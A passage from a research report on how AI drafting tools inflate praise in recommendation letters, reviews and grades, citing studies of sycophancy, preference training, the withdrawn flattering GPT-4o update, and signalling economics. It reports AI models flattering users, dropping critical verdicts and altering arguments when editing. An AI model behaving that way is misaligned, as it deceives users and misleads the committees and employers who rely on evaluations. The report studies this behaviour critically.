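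*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how pleasing the user can lead to praise for someone else. A manager has to review a subordinate who missed deadlines and did poor work while going through a divorce, and asks whether to give her a positive review. The sycophantic answer in the test praises the manager's empathy and recommends a positive review that focuses on the employee's potential. The manager has made the preferred answer fairly obvious, and following the advice would give the company a misleading review.

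The writer's mood may also matter. When Li, Menon and colleagues told models that the user had been feeling lonely, the share of critical verdicts that they dropped rose by another 13 percentage points on average. Even describing the user as joyful raised it by about eight points. Those verdicts were about the user's own conduct, so it is unclear whether a manager who says he is dreading a review would get a softer draft about his employee.

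A recommendation letter is supposed to convey what its writer thinks, so a draft should become warmer when a professor says that she admires the student. The draft is inflated only if it is warmer than her opinion. *BASIL* (2025) describes a design that helps to distinguish sycophancy from reasonable use of an opinion. It compares a model's answers when nobody has given an opinion, when a third party has, and when the user has. A shift in response to anyone's opinion may be a reasonable use of evidence, while an extra shift for the user's opinion suggests sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found such an extra shift. Models agreed with mistaken opinions substantially more when the prompt used "I believe" than when it used "They believe", and the user's claimed expertise made no consistent difference.

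For letters, a more direct test would have professors privately rate each student before opening the drafting tool. Other people would then read the drafts and guess the ratings. If their guesses were consistently higher than the professors' own ratings, the drafts would contain praise that the professors did not intend.

A letter that helps one candidate win a place can also harm the other applicants. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) had four models settle factual bets between the user and a friend to test whether harm to someone else changes a model's behaviour. All four tended to side with the user when this harmed nobody. When the friend would lose the bet as a result, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large overcorrected and leaned against the user. A request for a letter rarely mentions the other applicants, so it would not prompt that restraint. Researchers could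 add a sentence about them and see whether the praise falls.

A model's result on one test of sycophancy may be a poor predictor of its result on another. *Syco-bench* measures four kinds of sycophancy, including whether a model prefers an idea when it is the user's, and finds that they correlate only weakly across models. A school that wants a frank drafting tool would therefore learn little from a model's score for resisting false beliefs.

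### How preference training can reward flattery

Preference training usually comes after two other steps. A model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good answers, which people or existing models have written. Only then do they adjust it to earn reward from the preference model, the program that has learned to predict which answers people would choose. This rewards flattery if people choose flattering answers. To find out whether people do, Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The researchers then fitted this equation:

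probability that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Here *s* is the sum of the features on which the answers differ, each multiplied by a weight for how much people seem to value it. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points.

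A preference that small can still have a large effect after training. Suppose that an agreeable answer beats an equally good but cooler one 56% of the time. The equation gives 56% when *s* is 0.24, so a preference model would give the agreeable answer 0.24 points more reward. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities. A model that wrote agreeable answers 30% of the time would write them 59% of the time after training with β at 5, and 83% with β at 10. Real training also rewards other qualities, which can offset this effect.

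As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its preference model, the chatbot's feedback on arguments became more sycophantic, though it was already somewhat sycophantic before this training began. In a separate test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. The selected answers were less likely to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, so optimizing more strongly for the preference model's ratings does not increase every kind of sycophancy.

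Later work suggests that people only weakly prefer agreement, and that this preference depends on who is choosing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three collections of human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

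Agreement often helped an answer most when the user was right, and rewarding it then makes sense. But users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, also rewarded agreement with mistaken claims about morals and relationships. In those cases, they preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer was preferred slightly more often.

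Developers can also use a model instead of people to judge answers, and careless instructions to that model can reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking instructions for 20 desirable qualities. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with a set that rewarded the opposite quality. Models trained with the original instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite ones. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen qualities that seemed likely to produce it. When they chose qualities at random, the original instructions sometimes led to more inappropriate agreement than the opposite ones and sometimes to less.

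All of these results are about agreement with the user. People who compare two draft letters might also prefer the warmer one, but neither study tested that.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

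OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and began to withdraw it the following Monday. The company's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' reactions when it decided to release the update.

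The episode shows that a change in rewards can quickly make a widely used chatbot more flattering. It is weaker evidence about how chatbots evaluate other people, because OpenAI describes a chatbot flattering and validating its users. But a company that sells letter-drafting software could make a similar mistake if it asked only professors, and not admissions committees, whether the drafts were good.

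OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. They did not test drafting, but a tool that remembers a professor's views may be more likely to repeat them.

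### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They tested whether each version gave up a correct answer when the user objected, whether it shared the user's opinions, and whether its advice protected the user's self-image.

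In most cases, the models were already about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, the scores were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
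| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

These results do not completely rule out preference training as a cause of flattery. Many of the example answers used for fine-tuning were written by larger models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have learned flattery from those answers. The results also may not apply to much larger commercial models.

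The advice test may also count politeness as sycophancy. For example, it marks a reply as sycophantic if it validates the user's feelings, but a reply can do that and still disagree. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to sound more receptive, and similar measures flagged nearly every reply as validating or more positive. So part of the jump in the table may only mean that the models had learned to be polite.

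The tone of an evaluation can also differ from its judgement. A warm review can recommend rejection, and a reader who looks only at the recommendation will not be misled by its tone. Preference training could therefore make the wording kinder without making the judgement more generous.

### Different causes for different documents

Models' evaluations are more consistently warm in their wording than in their ratings. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of model feedback it analysed. Human teachers often start with a compliment too. But many models mark essays more harshly than people do, and when given real reviews, GPT-4o accepted fewer papers than ICLR did. They did this even though they had the kind of training that is supposed to make them generous.

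Imitation is a good explanation for the glowing letters that models write. Most reference letters were already very positive in the 1960s, so a model that reproduced the usual style would praise nearly everyone. Yang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, then measured how strongly each set of training text produced it. The sets that produced it most strongly were all example answers from supervised fine-tuning. They tended to include named individuals and words such as "pleased" and "glad", as recommendation letters do. But the researchers did not study letters, and the fact that a text strongly produces this pattern does not prove that it taught the model to flatter.

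Imitation of human reviewers is a poor explanation for the generous peer reviews that models write. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, including those for rejected papers. A model that imitated those reviewers would give similar scores, but several models gave scores two or three points higher.

Gaps in the notes probably matter most for letters and performance reviews. ChatGPT invented "groundbreaking discoveries" for a candidate when it had only a name and the type of award. But the request was for a letter of support, so it's hard to tell whether the praise came from the missing information or from the request. A better test would give a model six notes about a student and then 20, with the same balance of strengths and weaknesses. If the model praised the student less with 20 notes, the gaps would explain some of the praise. In peer review, the model has the whole paper, so missing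 information can't be the main reason for its high scores.

Models may not have learned how a particular conference uses its scoring scale, which may explain some of the peer-review results. GPT-5 ranked papers much as people did but scored them 2.5 points too high, as one would expect from a competent reviewer used to a different conference. Unfamiliarity with the scale would also explain why models can be too harsh on essays and too kind to papers, because it can cause errors in either direction.

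Other research also finds that scores depend on how a prompt describes the standard. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reviews evidence that changes to the marking criteria or the example scores can shift a model's marks substantially, even when human readers see no difference in meaning. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), a GPT model scored the same answers with a minimal prompt and with detailed criteria. The detailed criteria lowered the average from 7.04 to 6.60 on one set of questions and from 5.22 to 4.62 on another. A second model, JudgeLM, was less sensitive to the prompt.

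However, in Zhu and colleagues' test, explaining the scale to GPT-5-mini with example papers for each score removed only part of its inflation. Telling it to be extremely critical removed most of the rest. That instruction added no information about the scale, so it must have worked by changing the attitude the user seemed to want.

The likely causes differ by document. In letters, the writer's wishes, the customary style and sparse notes all encourage praise. In peer review, the rating scale and the wording of the instructions matter more, but neither explains why some models' scores are almost unrelated to human ones.

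### An experiment with 100 writers

Whatever the cause, the praise reaches a reader only if the person who signs the evaluation leaves it in. Abdulhai and colleagues studied how much of a model's influence remains when people can edit the text. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. The other 45 wrote without AI. Of the 55, 28 were light users, who had the model write less than 40% of their text, if any. The others relied on it heavily.

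Heavy users' essays were neutral on the question 68.9% more often than the control group's. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' would have been. Light users wrote essays much like the control group's, and usually asked the model for information or advice.

The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as the control group, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about a third, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment with 100 people.

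Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. A busy professor may likewise notice that a draft doesn't sound like her and still decide that it's good enough.

The participants wrote argumentative essays rather than evaluations, so they had no student or employee to protect, and nobody would use the essays to make a decision. If the effect carries over to evaluations, it looks more like compression than inflation, because drafts would make both strong praise and strong criticism more neutral.

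### When a model only edits the text

Light use may be less safe if it means asking a model to improve a finished draft. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after an expert commented. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same comments, so the researchers could compare each model's changes with the student's own.

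When the researchers asked for a general revision, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 17% to 53% more words that suggest trust. They also used 24% to 38% more negative words. The students usually changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5%.

Positive and negative words both became more common, so the essays became more emotional but only a little more positive overall. If a draft had 40 positive and 20 negative words per thousand, increases from the middle of each range would bring those counts to about 58 and 26, and the ratio of positive to negative words would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2. The same change in a manager's review might make both the praise and the criticism sound stronger. The essays changed more when the models did not have the expert's comments, so specific guidance may limit how much a model adds.

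Editing also sometimes changed the argument, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In Claude Haiku's version, the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, which is close to the opposite. The model also removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

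A similar change to a reference could turn "her strengths do not outweigh my doubts" into a recommendation. The writer would probably catch that reversal on a careful reading, but a missing "perhaps" is easier to overlook. Abdulhai and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often edits reverse an argument.

### Anchoring on the draft

Even a careful editor may not return to the judgement they would have made alone. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. People who have seen a number tend to stay close to it, even if they know it is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic experiment, in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

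The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates moved by about 0.36 points for every point on the wheel. If markers responded the same way, a suggested mark ten points higher would raise the final mark by between three and four points. The effect should be weaker in marking, because a teacher who has read the essay knows far more about it than most people know about UN membership. But a model's mark is at least meant to be relevant, so a teacher has more reason to trust it than a number on a wheel.

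The slightly higher scores in AI-assisted reviews at ICLR are consistent with some anchoring, though a few reviewers who copied the model's score could also have produced them.

People may also correct harsh drafts more readily than flattering ones. In the UNSW experiment, managers were more willing to use an algorithm's rating when it was high than when it was low. If they treat AI drafts the same way, evaluations would be too kind on average even if the model was too harsh as often as it was too generous.

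A draft could also change what the writer believes. Abdulhai and colleagues cite experiments in which AI help with messages affected how people perceived each other and what they decided. Their own study measured the position each essay took, not what its writer thought afterwards, so it can't show whether the heavy users had changed their minds. This matters for references because a committee that doubts a letter can phone the professor who signed it. She can be franker on the phone if the draft overstates her opinion, but if writing with the model has raised her opinion of the student, she will sincerely repeat the inflated praise.

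Models can anchor on people's scores too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests the effect of including an earlier score for the same work in the prompt, and concludes that it makes the model's judgement less independent. If a reviewer writes "I'm thinking of giving this a 6, what do you think?" and the model also gives a 6, the reviewer can't count on that as a second opinion.

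## What inflated praise does to the value of an evaluation

A recommendation letter is useful to an admissions committee if it changes what the committee believes. The *signal value* of an evaluation is how much it changes what a sensible reader believes about the person evaluated. This depends on how much more likely the writer was to write it for a strong candidate than for a weak one, so a warm letter has almost no signal value if the writer was about as likely to write it for either.

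### What a favourable letter tells its reader

Suppose 100 people apply for a course and 30 of them are strong. Referees write strong letters for 90% of the strong candidates and 30% of the weak ones, so 27 strong candidates and 21 weak ones have strong letters. A candidate with a strong letter has a 27 in 48 chance of being strong, or 56%. Without the letter, the committee would put that chance at 30%.

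Now suppose that drafting tools make praise easy, and strong letters go to 95% of strong candidates and 85% of weak ones. The committee gets 88 strong letters, and a candidate with one has only a 32% chance of being strong. If the committee fills 30 places at random from the candidates with strong letters, it will admit about 17 strong candidates in the first case and 10 in the second, compared with nine if it chose at random from all the applicants.

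A strong letter multiplies the odds that the candidate is strong by the ratio of the two percentages. That ratio is 3 in the first case (90 ÷ 30) and about 1.1 in the second (95 ÷ 85). If letters for strong and weak candidates look equally good, as ChatGPT's did in the West Virginia study, the ratio is 1 and the committee learns nothing from the letter.

Most of the information left in the second case is in the 12 letters that are not strong, because only about one in eight of the candidates they describe is strong. Readers of inflated letters therefore have good reason to look for faint praise. But they will also reject the occasional excellent student whose referee writes with restraint.

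### Shifts that readers can and cannot undo

Readers lose nothing from a uniform shift that they know about, because they can subtract it. They can't do this if only some evaluators use AI and nobody says who. To see how much that costs, we can extend the equation for ratings from the start of the report. The share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences in quality is

b²V ÷ (b²V + s² + p(1 − p)d²)

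Here *b* is how much a rating rises with quality, *V* is the variance of quality and *s*² is the variance of the noise. A share *p* of evaluators use AI, which raises their ratings by *d* points. The last term is the extra variation from not knowing which ratings AI has raised. The formula assumes that weak candidates are no more likely than strong ones to have an evaluator who uses AI.

Let *b*²*V* and *s*² both equal 1, so that without AI, half of the variation comes from quality. The table shows how different changes affect that share.

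| Change | Share of variation due to quality |
|---|---|
| No AI | 50% |
| One in five evaluators uses AI, which adds 0.3 points | 49.6% |
| One in five uses AI, which adds 2.5 points | 33% |
| Half use AI, which adds 2.5 points | 28% |
| Everyone uses AI, which adds 2.5 points | 50% |
| AI halves *b* for everyone and leaves the noise alone | 20% |
| AI halves the variance of the noise for everyone | 67% |

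The two values of *d* are close to gaps that researchers have measured in peer review. GPT-5 scored papers about 2.5 points higher than people did, while the AI-written reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026 scored papers about 0.3 points higher than human ones did. A hidden shift would therefore do serious damage if evaluators passed on a generous model's scores unchanged, and almost none if they behaved like the ICLR reviewers.

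The harm from uneven use is greatest when half of the evaluators use AI, and it disappears when all of them use it and get the same shift. If evaluators disclosed their AI use, readers could subtract the shift, and the share would return to 50% at any level of use.

Compression does more damage than any of the shifts in the table, even though it affects everyone equally and readers may know about it. This is only because the random errors stayed the same size while the gaps between candidates shrank. If a model halved both the gaps and the errors, readers could stretch the scale back out and recover all the original information.

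The last row shows the optimists' case, in which AI makes evaluations more informative by making them depend less on the writer's skill and mood. But a hidden shift can cancel this gain when only some evaluators use AI. If one in five uses it and it halves the variance of the noise in their evaluations, a shift of more than about 0.8 points leaves readers worse off than before AI.

### The writer's effort and the letter's content

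In the standard theory of signalling, which the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, an action shows that someone is able if it costs able people less than it costs others. Suppose that being taken for a strong applicant is worth 10 to anyone, and that each unit of quality in a written application costs a strong applicant 1 and a weak one 2. An application with a quality of 5 would cost a weak applicant 10, so they would gain nothing by submitting one. It would cost a strong applicant only 5, so they would still gain from it, and an employer can trust it as a sign of strength.

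Now an AI tool lowers the cost of each unit to 0.75 for strong applicants and 1 for weak ones. A weak applicant can reach a quality of 5 at a cost of 5, so a strong one has to reach 10 to stand out, at a cost of 7.5. Strong applicants are worse off even though each unit costs them less. Vaccari (2026) reaches this result in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, using a much fuller model that includes the companies selling the AI. In some cases, standing out costs more than it is worth, so strong and weak applicants submit the same thing and employers can't tell them apart.

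In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model young workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy none and work harder than before, because everyone less able now submits more. Something similar may happen to referees. A professor who wants to distinguish an outstanding student from others with polished letters may have to write a longer and more specific letter than she used to.

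The effort a referee puts into a letter is a sign of support, but readers lose that sign if AI can produce a detailed letter about anyone in a minute. The letter's content may also stop helping them compare students, if AI letters describe strong and weak students in the same terms. Either loss can happen without the other. A professor who dictates frank, specific notes and has a model write them up has made little effort, but her letters still distinguish her students. Another professor may spend an afternoon on every letter but call every student the best in years, so a committee can't use his letters to choose among them.

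### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to a market when writing became easy. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They collected data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. The platform records clicks, so they could estimate how long each worker spent reading the job description and writing the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

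A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the proposals on nine criteria. Five counted double and measured how well the proposal fitted the particular job, including whether the worker had clearly read the description. Workers got no credit on those five for text they had copied almost unchanged from another of their proposals.

Before ChatGPT, tailored proposals worked as signals in the way Spence's theory describes. The same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and workers who sent better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued tailoring enough that raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was about $150.

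From March 2024 onwards, the same improvement was worth only about $15. By then, the platform had its own AI tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on these AI-written proposals got lower scores. A high score no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well. The later sample of completed jobs is much smaller, but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

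Proposal scores were more spread out after ChatGPT than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences. Similarly, when a committee receives a varied set of AI-assisted letters, the variety may not reflect differences between the candidates.

To estimate how losing this signal affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability got 19% fewer jobs, those in the bottom fifth got 14% more, and wages fell by 5%. Employers hired less able workers but paid them less, so they were about as well off.

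The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still paid some attention to proposals in 2024. Galdin and Silbert also had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from workers' prices and the effort workers put into applying, assuming that able workers find it easier to apply well. If some workers were simply conscientious about applications, the simulation exaggerates the loss. Part of the effect comes from competition on price, because able workers tended to charge more. Universities don't choose students by price, so a committee that admits weaker students gets no discount to compensate.

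The study is only an analogy for recommendation letters, because applicants write about themselves and referees write about someone else. The effort an applicant puts in is evidence of the applicant's ability, but a referee's effort shows the referee's opinion of the candidate. A referee also has first-hand knowledge to report, which stays useful no matter how quickly a model writes the letter. And a professor who writes to the same committees every year has a reputation to protect, while most freelancers will never meet the employer again.

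Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing meant to persuade and writing meant to inform. AI damages persuasive writing because the effort it took used to separate strong applicants from weak ones, but AI can improve informative writing, such as a job description. A recommendation letter is usually meant to do both. Comments that only the student or employee will read are mostly meant to inform, so AI can do less damage there.

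*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) estimated a smaller effect in a set of experiments. When applicants and company founders could use ChatGPT, employers and investors were 4% to 9% less accurate at picking out the good ones. But they judged people from non-English-speaking countries more accurately. According to the paper, AI helped the experts in that group more than the non-experts, which made the experts easier to spot. Presumably the experts had more to say and had struggled to say it in English. The same could be true of referees who know a student well but write poorly, as advocates of AI drafting argue.

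### Why inflation spreads

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) offers an explanation for why evaluators inflate even when readers discount what they write. In its model, a school knows how good its students are, while employers know only how many As it gave. If the school gives a lot of As, employers can't tell whether its students were strong that year or it graded generously. The school cares about all its students' wages, but most about those of its good students.

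Suppose that one year in four is strong and the rest are weak, and that half of the students are good in a strong year and a quarter in a weak one. Suppose also that the school cares three times as much about a good student's wage as about a mediocre one's. The school then inflates grades in a third of the weak years, giving As to half of its students although only a quarter deserve them. Employers who see that half the class has As know that a strong year and an inflated one are equally likely. An A student is always good in a strong year and has an even chance of being good in an inflated one, so employers pay A students as though 75% of them were good.

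The employers are right on average, but good students who graduate in a strong year earn less than they should. The school also loses, because in weak years it does no better by inflating than by being honest, and in strong years employers distrust its honest grades. It would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, but it can't prove to employers that it has done so.

Chan and colleagues think the argument applies to other evaluators who care about the people or products they evaluate, including auditors and reviewers of stereo equipment. It seems to fit AI-drafted letters too, since a batch of glowing letters from one department could mean an unusually good year or a drafting tool that inflates praise. In the model, inflation can also spread between schools. If schools tend to have strong years at the same time, many As at one school make many As at another more believable.

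Reputation can limit this inflation. Sievertsen describes a later version of the model in which employers learn from experience, so a school that inflates this year's grades harms next year's students. A professor who sends students to the same few programmes every year is in a similar position, while a high-school teacher whose pupils apply to dozens of universities has less reason to worry about this.

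The best evidence that inflation leads to more inflation comes from an online labour market. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found in *Reputation Inflation* that the share of workers who got five stars out of five rose from 33% to 85% in six years. They estimate that more than half of the rise in average ratings came from employers lowering their standards. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for private ratings, which fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% had publicly given at least four stars.

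Filippas and colleagues argue that a low rating does more harm as it becomes rarer. When most workers have five stars, three stars can ruin a worker's prospects, so an employer who would once have given three now gives four, and four then becomes a bad rating. The platform later tested this by accident when it began to publish averages of the private ratings. It did not reveal who had given which rating, but the ratings began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Anonymity did not prevent the inflation because employers still did not want to hurt the worker.

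A small rise in praise from AI could therefore grow. If AI drafts make letters slightly warmer, referees who write their own will see that measured letters now hurt their students more, and some will add praise to keep up. If praise keeps rising, it eventually reaches the top of the scale, where readers can no longer correct for it. On that platform, the written comments also kept their meaning better than the star ratings did. AI drafting changes the comments directly, so readers may no longer be able to rely on them when the scores have lost their meaning.

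In a column for VoxEU, the economists Boleslavsky and Cotton argue that grade inflation can leave employers better off, even though generous grades convey less information. They argue that schools free to grade as they like have more reason to invest in teaching, and that employers can gain more from better graduates than they lose from vaguer grades. This defence works for schools because they can improve their students, but it is less convincing for letter writers, who typically start writing after most of the teaching is over.

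### Who loses when readers discount praise

When readers discount all praise by the same amount, they hurt the people who deserved it and help those who didn't. But readers seldom discount everyone equally. *Grade Inflation, Social Background, and Labour Market Matching* (Schwager, 2008) models employers who see a student's grade and social background. In the model, students from privileged families are more likely to have high ability when they leave school, for whatever reason, and employers know this.

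Suppose that 60% of privileged students and 30% of disadvantaged ones are able. If the school grades honestly, only able students get As, so an A means the same thing whatever the student's background. Now suppose the school also gives As to half of the less able students in each group. A privileged student with an A has a 75% chance of being able (60 out of 80), while a disadvantaged student with an A has a 46% chance (30 out of 65). The school has inflated grades at the same rate for both groups, but employers have reason to trust the privileged student's A more.

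In Schwager's model, disadvantaged students as a group earn less when grades are inflated. Able students from privileged families may gain, because their able but poorer classmates can no longer prove their ability and so no longer compete for the best jobs. He therefore argues that lenient grading is a poor way to promote social mobility.

Inflated praise weakens the argument that AI drafting is fairer to students who lack strong advocates. A polished letter helps such a student only as long as readers believe it. If readers come to suspect that any polished letter took little effort, they may still believe one from a famous professor at a famous university but doubt an equally good one from a college they have never heard of.

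Inflated grades can also harm students by changing how they work. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, used records from high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland to identify teachers who gave higher grades than their students' test scores and other characteristics predicted. Students with more generous teachers did slightly worse on later tests, were less likely to finish high school or go to college, and earned less. The effect on each student was small, but a teacher one standard deviation more generous than average lowered the combined lifetime earnings of their students by about $214,000 for each year of teaching.

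By contrast, students whose teachers were generous only at the pass mark were less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate from high school. Denning and colleagues suggest that high standards for good grades encourage students to study, while failing a class can push weak students out of school. None of this involved AI, and a recommendation letter comes too late to affect how hard a student worked. But the findings suggest that a generous AI marking tool could do harm even if no employer saw the marks.

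### What readers rely on instead

Readers who trust one source less give more weight to the others. Suppose that a committee judges candidates by their letters and by the prestige of their universities. The errors in the letters have a variance of 1 and the errors in prestige have a variance of 4. If the errors are unrelated, the best policy is to weight each source in proportion to one divided by its error variance, which gives letters 80% of the weight and prestige 20%. In the earlier example, one in five writers used AI, which added 2.5 points. That hidden shift doubles the variance of the errors in the letters, so prestige should now get a third of the weight, even though the committee's opinion of prestigious universities hasn't changed.

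Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have made a similar change. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a separate study of the platform, which estimates that the link between a cover letter's quality and the chance of a reply from the employer fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived. Employers gave more weight to work histories, which makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

The alternatives may also be much less informative. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything employers could see about a worker besides the price and proposal, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Referees' names may not be much more informative. The astronomers who criticised letters in their field complained that committees already give too much weight to letters from prominent scientists they know.

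Tests are harder to inflate, at least when they are supervised. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, moved its exams to test centres wherever it could in March 2026 because of concerns about the security of remote exams. Tests may also be fairer than they look. Schwager cites a study of a large retailer that introduced formal tests for job applicants. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the company did not hire fewer of them, probably because managers who had a test score had less reason to judge people by their group. But a written test can't show whether someone is reliable or good to work with, which is part of what committees hope to learn from letters.

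Vaccari's model includes evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Longer trials can help employers separate strong applicants from weak ones, but in some cases they make it more profitable for the AI company to stop selling to strong applicants and help weak ones blend in with them. The employer then learns less than before. This is a theoretical possibility that no one has yet observed.

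### When the reader is also a model

Some employers and training programmes now use language models to read applications, and a model may not discount praise as an experienced human reader would. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers? (2025)* reports that models gave higher scores to papers to which the researchers had added exaggerated and unsupported claims. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked papers down for sounding cautious rather than rewarding them for sounding confident. Either tendency would favour inflated letters over measured ones.

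A model's evaluation can also depend on which model wrote the text. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, nine models scored cover letters that eleven models had written for the same candidates. When the evaluators saw only the letters, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, about 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. Letters from the two small models that people can run free on a laptop scored below average. Some models also favoured their own writing, though Claude Haiku 4.5 barely did.

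These differences shrank when the models also had the candidate's CV. The most favoured writer's advantage dropped to 0.12 points, and the models agreed closely on which candidates were better. But in the worst combination of writers and evaluator, about two in 25 well-qualified candidates still lost their places to weaker ones only because of the model that had written their letter. Candidates can choose their own writing tool, but if the same bias affects recommendation letters, their chances could also depend on which tool a professor uses.

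A model can also extract useful information from human letters. Morales-Ramirez and colleagues had ChatGPT score 88 letters for 30 doctors who had trained in obstetrics and gynaecology at one hospital. Half of the doctors had later shown persistent weaknesses in their training. ChatGPT took about 45 seconds per letter, while experienced human readers took about seven minutes.

ChatGPT scored each letter in three ways. The first score counted set phrases, adding two points for phrases such as "exceptional student" or "one of the best" and subtracting points for "satisfactory" or "struggled". Doctors who later had problems averaged 4.5 on this score, compared with 6.0 for the others. The other two scores, for how detailed the letter was and how fully it described the applicant's abilities, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers seem to have counted letters about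 the same doctor as separate cases, which would make the evidence weaker than it looks.

These doctors trained between 2013 and 2023, so referees wrote nearly all of their letters before ChatGPT existed. The useful information was in each referee's choice between "exceptional" and "satisfactory", which is also the choice a drafting tool can most easily make for them. If a tool calls every student exceptional, a model that counts such phrases will score every letter highly and no longer identify the doctors who later struggle.

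## What institutions can do

An institution needs to know which problem it is addressing, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Disclosing AI use can help readers correct for praise that is inflated equally for everyone, but when AI compresses the differences between candidates, a remedy has to get those differences into the evaluation. Rules about wording won't restore the effort that readers took as a sign of support. Most remedies tried on a large scale come from scientific conferences.

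### Bans

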